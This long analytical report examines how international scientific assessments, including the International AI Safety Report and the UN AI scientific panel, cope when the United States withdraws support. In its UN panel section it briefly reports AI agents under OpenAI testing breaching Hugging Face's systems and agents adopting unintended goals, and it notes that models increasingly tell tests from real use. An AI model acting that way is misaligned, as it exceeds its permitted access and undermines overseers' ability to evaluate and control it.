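The second edition is narrower than the first. It gives eight risks their own sections, down from 13. It no longer has separate sections on bias, the research gap between rich and poor countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, but it adds one on human autonomy.

Bengio writes that after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the scope to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. The team wanted to complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Mila reports that Bengio also co-chairs that panel.

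Some readers will suspect American pressure. Kratsios complained in New Delhi about "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and bias and the environment are among the subjects that disappeared. Large American developers probably disliked the sections on copyright and market concentration too.

The American departure probably didn't cause the cuts, since the United States still had a nominee during the planning phase, from February to July 2025. The published documents don't rule out that the team dropped these subjects to keep the United States involved, but that would have been an odd way to do it. The report kept its sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and the last is surely close to what Kratsios means by "speculative". The stated reason is more convincing, particularly since a second panel was about to cover the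 wider field.

### Use and praise

Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition, and the British minister wrote that the India AI Impact Summit would showcase it. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but does not mention the report or any other scientific assessment of the risks.

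The declaration, which the United States and 89 other countries endorsed, doesn't mention the report. Neither did a revised draft that European officials received on 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same paragraph on security as the final text, almost word for word. American negotiators may have asked for a deletion before 10 February, but there is no sign that they did. Of the 29 countries with nominees on the report's panel, 27 endorsed the declaration, so they either didn't insist on a mention or didn't get one.

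The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before the report's first full edition, so the Act can't have drawn on it. The people who apply the Act's rules for general-purpose models do know the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the panel of scientists that advises on those rules, informally reviewed the second edition. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, and about AI that improves itself. The report covers both subjects. These links are a plausible route for influence, but they don't show that anyone changed a rule or opened an inquiry because of the report.

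Although the federal government has stepped back, American states can still draw on the report when they legislate. But the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes a federal order of December 2025 that aims to override state laws conflicting with national AI policy and sets up a task force to challenge them in court. A state that based a safety law on the report might have to defend it there. There are no clear cases of a state law that rests on the 2026 edition. It is easier to trace the influence of legislation on the report, in which Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements.

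Other governments have mostly circulated the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, introduces the first edition and its Australian contributors. In Washington, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, held a seminar on the second edition within days of its release. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, covered it for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, and highlighted the report's call for cooperation. The report therefore had an audience in the American capital without the US government's help.

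None of this passes the fourth test, on use, because the report has many readers but very little documented use. It would be unfair to call the report a failure, since governments rarely say which document changed their minds and the second edition is only ten months old. GEO-7 had little more documented use after its first year. It is also hard to blame the weak record on the lack of American backing, because the first edition had that backing and the evidence that it changed any government's decisions is no stronger.

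### Testing models without discussing the risks

The US government still does some international work on AI safety as a member of a network of ten government bodies that study how to measure and test advanced models. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes shared practices for automated tests and lists questions the members have not settled. Through this network, American officials are helping to improve the evidence for the International AI Safety Report, which their government declines to endorse. Bengio's team needs better tests because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

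The network and its American member have both dropped the word "safety" from their names. That fits the administration's preferences elsewhere. It will cooperate on measurement and standards, which help American companies sell their products, but it dislikes meetings about danger. In the autumn of 2025 Uma Kalkar, who helps run international events on AI safety, told Axios that the events had "had U.S. presence", though "not necessarily always government presence".

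US domestic policy was less predictable in 2026. According to Chatham House, the administration took the security risks of advanced AI seriously enough to restrict Anthropic's models, then reversed itself. Kratsios had dismissed "speculative risks" only four months before. A government that restricts models on security grounds could use a shared account of what they can do, so US interest in the report may return.

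The report also faces more competition for governments' attention. In the summer of 2026, leaders of AI companies joined the G7 summit in Évian, France, and all 193 UN members were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings notes that the Geneva meeting drew on the UN panel's first report.

A long interruption would also do more damage to this report than to a climate assessment. Bengio introduced the 2025 updates because a yearly publication couldn't keep up with AI. The second edition describes agents that can reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and newer models can already handle much longer ones. The firmest promise of a third edition is still the one Britain made in January 2025.

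The United States could return without ratifying a treaty or paying arrears. The original rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, and a government joins by nominating one person.

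## The UN scientific panel on AI, begun without United States support

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers some of the same topics as the International AI Safety Report, but the United States has opposed it almost from the start. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the American delegation asked for a vote and voted against the appointments. The panel first met less than three weeks later. By the end of September it had published a preliminary report and a brief on a security breach involving two American companies.

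### Forty members and no plenary

Governments decided to create the panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology. Eleven months later, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out the details. Members serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates. They must publish a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. Like the IPCC, the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

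UN Secretary-General António Guterres ran an open call for members, which drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed them. Under the resolution, he was to balance regions and genders, exclude UN employees, and choose at most two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Governments could nominate candidates, but he only had to give their nominees "due consideration". He then recommended a single list of 40 people to the General Assembly.

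The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

No government approves what the panel writes. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. Governments use the Dialogue to discuss what to do about the panel's evidence.

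The resolution gives the panel no budget. It asks Guterres to provide staff "within existing resources" and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which have to be public. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, but Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* says that office has only a handful of secured posts and itself relies heavily on voluntary money. Spain offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, and Bengio has since asked governments to keep funding such meetings. The panel has also had help from outside the UN from several people at Mila, his institute in Montreal, who contributed to the preliminary report.

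### The vote of 12 February 2026

The founding resolution passed without a vote in August 2025. That day the United States demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The American delegation was evidently willing to oppose a text alone, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American objection to the AI panel.

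Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who works for the state-owned bank Sberbank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and so did China and Russia.

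The American representative stated a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" a technology on which economic and strategic competition will depend. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace and reports that the United States also would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it disliked "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

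The charge of overreach is weak against the panel, which can't regulate anything. It is slightly stronger against the Dialogue, although that meeting can't bind anyone either. The worry about authoritarian regimes has some basis, since the panel includes two Chinese experts and a Russian, but they are three of 40 members and none can veto a text.

The strongest American objection is about transparency. The resolution required published criteria, but Guterres did not have to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. Britain, which supports the panel, also pressed for openness and urged the new members to publish their rules for writing reports and settling disagreements.

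### Americans on the panel

Two members are American, the most that the rules allow. They are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Anyone could answer the open call, so neither needed the US government's support. Unlike at the IPCC, American scientists therefore did not have to build an alternative route onto the panel.

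The limit of two members per country applies to nationality, not to where members work. Besides the two Americans, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists two members at Princeton, one at Carnegie Mellon and one at Washington University in St. Louis. Another four work for Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. None of the members works for OpenAI or Anthropic. In total, ten of the 40 members, or a quarter, work for American universities, companies or other organizations, compared with a third of the experts behind the AI Safety Report. The count excludes Ressa, who also teaches at Columbia University.

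Many of the members from developing countries have also moved abroad. Eight of the 40 members are African nationals, for instance, and four of them hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. The panel still gives Africa a larger role than the AI Safety Report does, because the panel's African members help write the text, while the nominees of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda can only comment on the report's drafts.

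### From Madrid to Geneva

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting in New York on 3 March 2026, and Guterres attended. Most members presumably joined by video, since the panel describes its April meeting in Madrid as its first in person. The panel had less than three months to write a report that most of the world's governments were waiting for. Its members split into seven working groups, and most attended two or three meetings a week.

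In Madrid the members also agreed on what to do if one of them refused to accept a finding. Bengio explained the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). At the end of the drafting, each member could sign off on the whole text or have a disagreement printed at the back. Nobody asked for a disagreement to be printed. To reach agreement, however, the members left out or softened points that too few of them supported. Ressa told delegates that they would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

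About 35 delegations spoke at that meeting, and the United States was not among them. China and the developing countries' negotiating group hoped for practical recommendations, while India warned the panel to stay away from policy and to give the benefits of AI as much attention as the risks. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because it would otherwise become politicised very quickly. Keeping to that may be difficult, since Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* treats a global AI fund run through the UN as the panel's own proposal.

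The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), the panel found that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. One is the United States, and the other is presumably China.

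Ressa told the Assembly that the AI Safety Report had been an important source. So some of the findings that the US government declined to back in February reached every UN member in July, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel called its report preliminary because it had little time, and plans to finish a full one for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### A breach at two American companies

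In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the immediate lesson of the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried about current training methods, which can lead agents to adopt goals that their developers did not intend. It concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might happen. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage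 similar dangers but made no recommendations.

The panel did all this without help from the US government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists its evidence as disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Because the companies and METR described the same events, the panel could at least compare their accounts.

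But it depended on the companies' willingness to talk. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives were still pressing OpenAI for details in late July, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the panel could have done little, because the resolution gives it no power to demand records or question staff.

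A government could have used such powers on the panel's behalf, much as air accident investigators obtain records from an airline. But American support would not have guaranteed this help. The AI Safety Report had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish about its o3 model even while the United States was taking part.

The panel can study an event inside an American company if the company discloses it, and probably can't otherwise. This limits what it can learn about AI incidents in general, because the incidents that become public may differ from those that stay private, just as the Arctic stations that still share data are warmer than those in Siberia. The brief acknowledges part of this problem, noting that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

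### Too far from governments, or too close to industry

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, examines the panel's design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that a scientific body must listen to governments to be politically legitimate, but stay independent of them to be scientifically credible. Too much government involvement harms the science, and too little makes the findings irrelevant. The IPCC and IPBES handle this by giving governments and experts separate roles, under detailed rules adopted by a plenary. The UN panel has no plenary, and Oweke calls its founding resolution vague. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but rich countries refused.

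The recent history of the other bodies makes the rich countries' choice look sensible. Governments that could approve texts used that power to leave GEO-7 without a summary and the IPCC without a timetable. The UN panel went from its first meeting to a published report in four months, which no body with line-by-line approval could match. But Oweke is right that the choice has drawbacks. The IPCC's slow cycle leaves time for repeated outside review, and he notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments also find it easier to ignore a text they had no hand in.

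Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry while four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September, a newspaper investigation raised a related concern. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts".

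Ressa had described the panel's safeguards to the General Assembly in June. Members keep their declarations of interest up to date, and the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. These are reasonable precautions, and a member's tie to a donor doesn't prove that it influenced the text. The panel's remark about neglected cybersecurity, for example, did not favour OpenAI. But while the resolution requires the panel's own donations to be public, it lets members disclose their interests without publishing them. Readers have to trust that someone else has checked those interests, which leaves the panel in a weak position because the United States already accuses it of secrecy.

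Other critics think the panel has adopted the industry's way of describing AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act still says that such a system is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition refers to machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this wording and overlook the people responsible.

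He also quotes a contrary passage from the same report, in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The panel therefore has not overlooked developers, and a definition that begins "broadly speaking" is unlikely to end up in a law. Still, the panel would have been wiser to keep a reference to human designers, which it could have done without losing accuracy.

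Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. In their view, OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do, and the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would rather rely on legal liability, which doesn't require settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe. They also object to language that gives software human motives. The panel warns in the brief that words such as "goal" and "try" are only shorthand, but they find that it then does not follow its own warning.

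Their point about language is fair. The choice between bad training and bad management is less convincing, because a company can be at fault for both, and the panel named both. The brief also discusses liability, including how hard it may be to prove what caused the harm or make one firm pay for a very large loss.

The US government accuses the UN of trying to stifle the AI industry, while these critics think the panel is too favorable to the industry. Better procedures might satisfy some of the critics but would not remove the American objection to a UN role in AI.

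### No income to replace, no approval to lose

The IPCC had to cut its plans when American money stopped. The UN panel never counted on an American contribution, so it doesn't face the same shortfall. But resolution 79/325 doesn't provide for a trust fund like the IPCC's, which leaves the panel with much less to draw on if money runs short. The panel also depends indirectly on American money, because its staffing relies on the UN's existing resources and the United States owes a larger share of the UN's regular budget than any other country. If the United States pays late or not at all, the UN's digital office may have fewer people to lend the panel.

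Starting without the United States also spared the panel the disruption of an American departure. When the American government left IIASA, Britain followed and the Soviet Union nearly did. The 117 governments that voted for the panel's members already knew that the United States refused to support it. That refusal has been stable, so they have no new reason to reconsider, and other countries can plan around it.

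The panel's disadvantage is that it has no history with the US government. American delegations helped approve the IPCC's summaries for more than three decades, so a judge, a governor or a later president can still quote sentences that the US government once agreed to. The UN panel has no comparable record. At most, the United States acquiesced to its creation by staying silent in August 2025, when the founding resolution passed without a vote.

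American scientists already serve on the panel. A friendlier US administration could also give it money, share the results of government tests on AI models, or nominate candidates when the current terms end in February 2029.

The panel's future is uncertain because the General Assembly can decide whether to continue it during the session that opens in September 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact. Before then, the chairs of the New York Dialogue are due to consult governments on shared priorities for governing AI. Those talks will give the first good indication of whether negotiators use the panel's findings. The United States will have one vote on whether to continue the panel, as it did in February 2026, but considerably more influence over the UN budget that pays for the panel's staff.

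## What the cases share and where they differ

Each row of the table is one withdrawal, so the climate panel appears twice.

| Case | What went missing | Share of money lost | Who filled the gap | Authorship | Finished? | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA, 1982 | Government money, academy's membership | Up to a third of dues | Second academy, with private gifts | No recorded loss | Yes, acid-rain model | Basis of a 1994 treaty |
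| Agriculture assessment, 2008 | Full approval by three governments | None known | No gap | No change | Yes, with approved summary | Campaigners and scholars |
| GEO-7, 2025 | Approval of the summary | None known | Nobody | No change | Yes, without approved summary | Little so far |
| Climate panel, 2017 | Money | 45% of 2016 income | European governments | No clear effect | Yes, in 2023 | UN climate talks |
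| Climate panel, 2025 | Money, staff, nominations, delegation | 27% of 2024 income | Universities for nominations, almost nobody for cash | 55 authors based in the US, down from 74 | In progress | Too early |
| IPBES, 2025–26 | Money, delegation | Roughly 14% of a year's budget | EU and Britain, in part | Too early | Yes, business report | Too early |
| Arctic programme, since 2022 | Contact with Russia, much of its data | Little | Satellites and new stations, in part | Fewer joint projects | Yes, a year late | Unclear |
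| AI Safety Report, 2026 | Nominee and endorsement | None known | No gap | 20 of 60 experts at US institutions, down from 27 of 63 | Yes | Source for the UN panel |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | Support, from the start | None promised | No gap | Two Americans among 40 members | Preliminary report | Too early |

All the bodies have produced something since the withdrawal, except the climate panel in its current cycle. They differ much more in how they replaced what they lost and in who used their work.

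### Small sums that donors don't always replace

The American contributions were small for a government, at roughly $1 million to $2 million a year for each body. Other donors to the climate panel quickly replaced all of the lost money in 2017 but not in 2025, although the second loss was about a quarter smaller. Donors can more easily afford to replace a small contribution, but they must also be willing to do so.

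An early start may help. IIASA's supporters formed a planning group a year before the American money stopped, whereas the climate panel's secretariat asked members for more money in July 2025, five months after the United States stopped attending.

An agency with a large budget can also survive losing a major funder. In 2018 the United States announced that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The agency lobbied other governments to pledge more and kept operating (Debre and Dijkstra 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*).

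In five of the nine cases, the bodies had little or no documented loss of funding, so their finances are not evidence that they could withstand a cut.

### What a university can replace

American scientists have kept writing in every case where their government stepped back, so authorship is the easiest thing to preserve. Non-governmental bodies helped at IIASA and the climate panel. The AI bodies hardly needed such help because experts can write for them without a government's nomination.

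Private bodies can supply people, and sometimes money, in place of a state, but they can't take over its powers as a government. A university can't free a federal scientist to take part, report a country's emissions or vote in a plenary. Even where the rules allow a private body to take a state's place, it needs money, which Britain's Fellowship of Engineering failed to raise for IIASA.

### Leaving halfway

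Partial withdrawal seems to have done the climate panel less harm than full withdrawal. The panel coped well in 2017, when the United States stopped paying but kept its delegation, and has struggled since losing both the money and the delegation. However, the full withdrawal may not explain all of the difference, because other donors also gave less in 2025 than they had a few years earlier, and the dispute over the report dates had already begun.

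GEO-7 is a clear counterexample, because a full American exit would have left the other governments with one fewer opponent. Russia, too, has used the seat it kept on the Arctic Council to block a workshop.

So the harm depends less on how much a state withdraws than on how it uses the powers it keeps.

### Members that stay and block

The climate panel is the best evidence that, under consensus rules, the remaining members can do more harm than the one that left. Without American money, the trust fund would still have lasted until at least 2028, but the members' failure to agree on a budget nearly stopped the panel's spending at the end of 2026. Consensus rules alone don't cause deadlock, though, since IPBES members reached agreement under them in Manchester.

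In Debre and Dijkstra's sample of 150 international organisations, 60 could decide by majority, and 12 of those died, on average after about 15 years. In roughly their first ten years, organisations that could decide by majority were more likely to die than those that required consensus, and after that they were less likely to. This evidence suggests that majority voting would suit a climate panel founded in 1988 better than it would suit a new body. But the organisations that survive a decade of majority voting may be the ones whose members get along.

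Majority approval also makes an assessment somewhat less legitimate. Only 58 governments approved the agriculture summary, about half of those that had taken part in the assessment. Under consensus, every government shares responsibility for the text, but they may fail to agree on one.

Few governments have called a report unfair because the United States did not take part. Complaints about fairness have more often concerned poorer countries, as with the climate panel's online session.

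### Use comes late, with or without the state

IIASA's acid-rain model is the only work in the table that clearly shaped a treaty after the withdrawal, and that took 12 years. Five of the other cases date from 2025 or 2026, so it is unsurprising that there is little record of their use.

American support does not guarantee that an assessment will be used either, as the first edition of the AI Safety Report showed. IIASA also benefited from having a model that covered Europe and not the United States, which had stopped funding the institute.

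### UNESCO and fixed dues

Most of the bodies in the table rely on voluntary contributions. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, instead charges its members fixed dues, and the United States is about to leave it for the third time.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes the United States' departures from UNESCO and its returns. The Reagan administration announced the first exit in 1983, and it took effect at the end of 1984. George W. Bush's administration rejoined in 2003. By then UNESCO had cut its budget and reformed its hiring, and the administration wanted international support for the Iraq war. The first Trump administration left in 2018, citing anti-Israel bias among other complaints. The Biden administration rejoined in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence over global standards.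 The second Trump administration's exit takes effect on 31 December 2026.

The funding losses don't match these dates exactly. The first exit cost UNESCO about a quarter of its dues, and UNESCO cut its budget and staff. The United States then stopped paying in 2011, seven years before it left again, which removed about 22 percent of the dues. It stopped because American law bars funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member. For 2014 and 2015, UNESCO's members approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million. By 2025, UNESCO put the American share at about 8 percent of its total budget and planned no layoffs. This share looks smaller partly because the total includes voluntary contributions, which UNESCO had worked to increase.

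Fixed dues protected UNESCO in two ways. They capped the share any one member paid, while the climate panel, which had no cap, got 45 percent of its 2016 income from the United States. They also turned missed payments into a debt. When the United States returned in 2023, it owed roughly $600 million and agreed to pay it off, but the money came too late to save the programmes UNESCO had cut a decade earlier.

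However, fixed dues also let an organisation grow so large that no single friendly government can replace a major member's funding. The cut in UNESCO's spending plan was $73 million a year, about 40 times the American contribution to the climate panel in 2024. France could make up most of the panel's loss with a single pledge, but no European government was likely to do the same for UNESCO.

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) had a similar experience. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) report in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017.

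When its largest contributor leaves, a body with fixed dues may lose a smaller share of its income than one with voluntary funding, but it is likely to lose more money.

### How often international organisations die

A handful of cases can't show how common these patterns are, but studies of hundreds of organisations can help. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations founded since 1815, of which 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. *What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

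Nearly half of the 218 organisations that died had merged with another body or had a successor. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, found that 21 of a slightly larger group of 26 survived in part, through legal ties or assets that passed to other institutions.

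Debre and Dijkstra studied 150 organisations to find out which features help them last. They used a survival model, which estimates how each feature changes an organisation's risk of shutting down from one year to the next. By 2014, 36 had shut down, 16 had been replaced by a successor, nine had merged into another organisation and 89 still existed.

Staff size mattered most. In the period since 1945, the risk of death for an organisation with more than 50 staff was about a ninth of that for a smaller one, other things being equal. Over the whole period since 1815, it was a little under a quarter. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations. Treaty clauses meant to make organisations flexible, such as rules for amendment or withdrawal, had no measurable effect on survival.

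Staff may protect an organisation by finding compromises or new donors. UNESCO's staff, for example, led the response to its budget crisis after 2011. But governments also give more staff to organisations they already value, and Debre and Dijkstra don't claim to have separated the two effects. The AI Safety Report, with a secretariat of 14, would fall well inside the riskier group.

### Alive on paper

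An organisation can survive and still do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 by whether they met and whether their members traded as much as a standard model predicted. The model bases its predictions on the size of two economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. Gray called an organisation a "zombie" if it kept meeting but its members traded less than predicted.

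About 52 percent of the organisations were alive by this test, nearly 38 percent were zombies and about 10 percent were dead. Organisations tended to do better when their staff could act independently and worked in a city where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department offers its employees there. This measure is indirect, since hardship pay also reflects crime and political instability, which can hold back trade by themselves.

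Trade is not a useful measure of a scientific assessment, but a later framework is easier to apply. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past record. When meetings continue but outputs decline, the organisation may be stagnating or preparing for change. The body that ran the Marshall Plan in Europe was in this condition in the late 1950s, before its members turned it into the OECD in 1961.

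The climate panel now looks much the same. It meets as often as ever but still has no dates for its main reports. Gray advises finding out whether such a body lacks capacity or its members lack the will to act, because extra resources can't settle a quarrel among members. December's budget deadlock showed that the panel's immediate problem is its members.

### Why states leave and how often they return

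Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, mostly from news reports. About four-fifths were withdrawals and the rest suspensions. There have been three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, with no rising trend. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when their power was declining. By some calculations, states did not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave.

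von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that leaving is usually a last attempt to bargain for change. This fits UNESCO, which reformed before the United States came back in 2003, and to some extent IIASA, where American money returned with conditions on the research. It fits the January 2026 order much less well. The order covered 66 bodies at once and named no reform that would bring the United States back to the IPCC or IPBES.

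Estimates of the share of states that return after withdrawing range from 40 percent in the 2024 study to about half in the 2026 paper. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which shut down, and later rejoined six of them.

The 2024 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a survival model to test whether withdrawals make international organisations more likely to die. It covered 532 organisations, of which 136 had died. An ordinary member's exit made no measurable difference. When a founding member left, the risk of death in the following year was about five times as high, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 times to nearly 20. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk also rose with the share of members leaving. The published version did not, so that result seems to depend on the model's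 setup.

The exit of an economically powerful state appeared to help an organisation survive. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died. But the estimated effect is implausibly large, since it puts the risk of death after such an exit at practically zero. It probably reflects only that no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful state left. Powerful states may also tend to join sturdier organisations.

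These two findings are hard to apply to the United States, which is often both a founder and the richest member. The US withdrawal from IPBES, for instance, should raise that body's risk because the United States was a founder, but lower it because the United States is a powerful state.

The study also links a state's return to an organisation's survival. Part of that link is automatic, because a state can't rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

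These figures apply only loosely to scientific assessments, because the studies cover formal organisations with at least three member states and a secretariat. Only a few of the 66 bodies in the American order qualify. Of the cases here, UNESCO fits the definition best, while IIASA's members were not states and the AI Safety Report has no members.

### Free of an objector, or cut off from influence

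One reading of the record is that an exit removes a powerful objector. States that leave tend to be outliers, so the remaining members should agree more easily. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that World Health Organization members might not have agreed on a pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. The contrast between the IPBES meeting in Manchester and the GEO-7 talks in Nairobi three months earlier also fits this reading.

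The opposite reading is that the body loses influence where it matters most. The International Bauxite Association, a producers' club, is an example from another field. Australia, which mined about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it was leaving. The association collapsed within a few years because it had little power over the market without its largest producer. An AI assessment has a similar problem if the government that oversees most of the leading developers ignores it. David Obura made a version of this argument about IPBES when he said the damage comes after the plenary.

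The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about writing and approving a report and the other is about using it. The absence of the United States could give IPBES a stronger text but also reduce its effect on American companies. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing what governments did with similar reports before and after an exit, both in the state that left and elsewhere. Nobody has done this for any of the nine cases.

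These nine cases can't settle how assessments survive a major state's withdrawal. Eight involve the United States, and five of those fall in 2025 and 2026, under one administration and during the same period of financial pressure on other donors, so those five are closer to one event than to five separate tests. Manchester and Nairobi make the best pair for comparison, but they also differed in subject and in how much governments had to lose. The ninth case involves Russia, which kept its seat on the Arctic Council, so it doesn't show what happens when an objecting state leaves.

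The selection is also biased toward survival, since none of the nine bodies collapsed after the withdrawal. Readers can learn from such cases how a body survives, but not how likely it is to survive.

The cases still rule out the strongest version of each reading. The climate panel remained deadlocked after losing its American delegation, so the absence of one powerful state is not always enough for the rest to agree. European governments based a treaty on a model that IIASA had developed without American government money, so a body can lose a superpower's support and still influence the governments that need its work.

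## What would keep AI safety reports working if a major state stays out

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have both kept publishing without the US government's support. But American professors still write for them and American companies still supply information, so neither has had to work entirely without the United States. A harsher test is to imagine removing all American involvement, one function at a time, and ask which loss would stop the work. The same test is worth applying to Britain, which hosts the AI Safety Report, and to China, the other leading developer of AI.

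### Without anything American

The table assumes that American universities and companies stop taking part along with their government, whether under orders or by choice.

| Function | Loss to the AI Safety Report | Loss to the UN panel | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | None known | Part of the UN budget behind its staff | Other governments, foundations |
| Secretariat | None | Some borrowed staff | Other UN agencies |
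| Authors | 20 of 60 experts | 10 of 40 members | Experts elsewhere |
| Evidence | Most inside information on leading models | The same | Nobody, for closed models |
| Acceptance | One government | One government | Not needed to publish |
| Use | Federal decisions | Federal decisions | US states and other governments, in part |

Money matters least to keeping the reports going. The AI Safety Report's secretariat has 14 people. If each costs £100,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, the office costs £1.4 million a year, about a sixth of what the climate panel planned to spend in 2026. Many governments could afford that. The UN panel is more vulnerable because it borrows staff. Other UN agencies could lend it people, but Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that these agencies fight over mandates and shrinking donations, so they may be reluctant to help.

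Replacing the authors would be harder but still possible. The UN's open call drew about 65 candidates for every seat, which suggests that other countries have enough qualified people. Fewer of them will know the leading American companies well.

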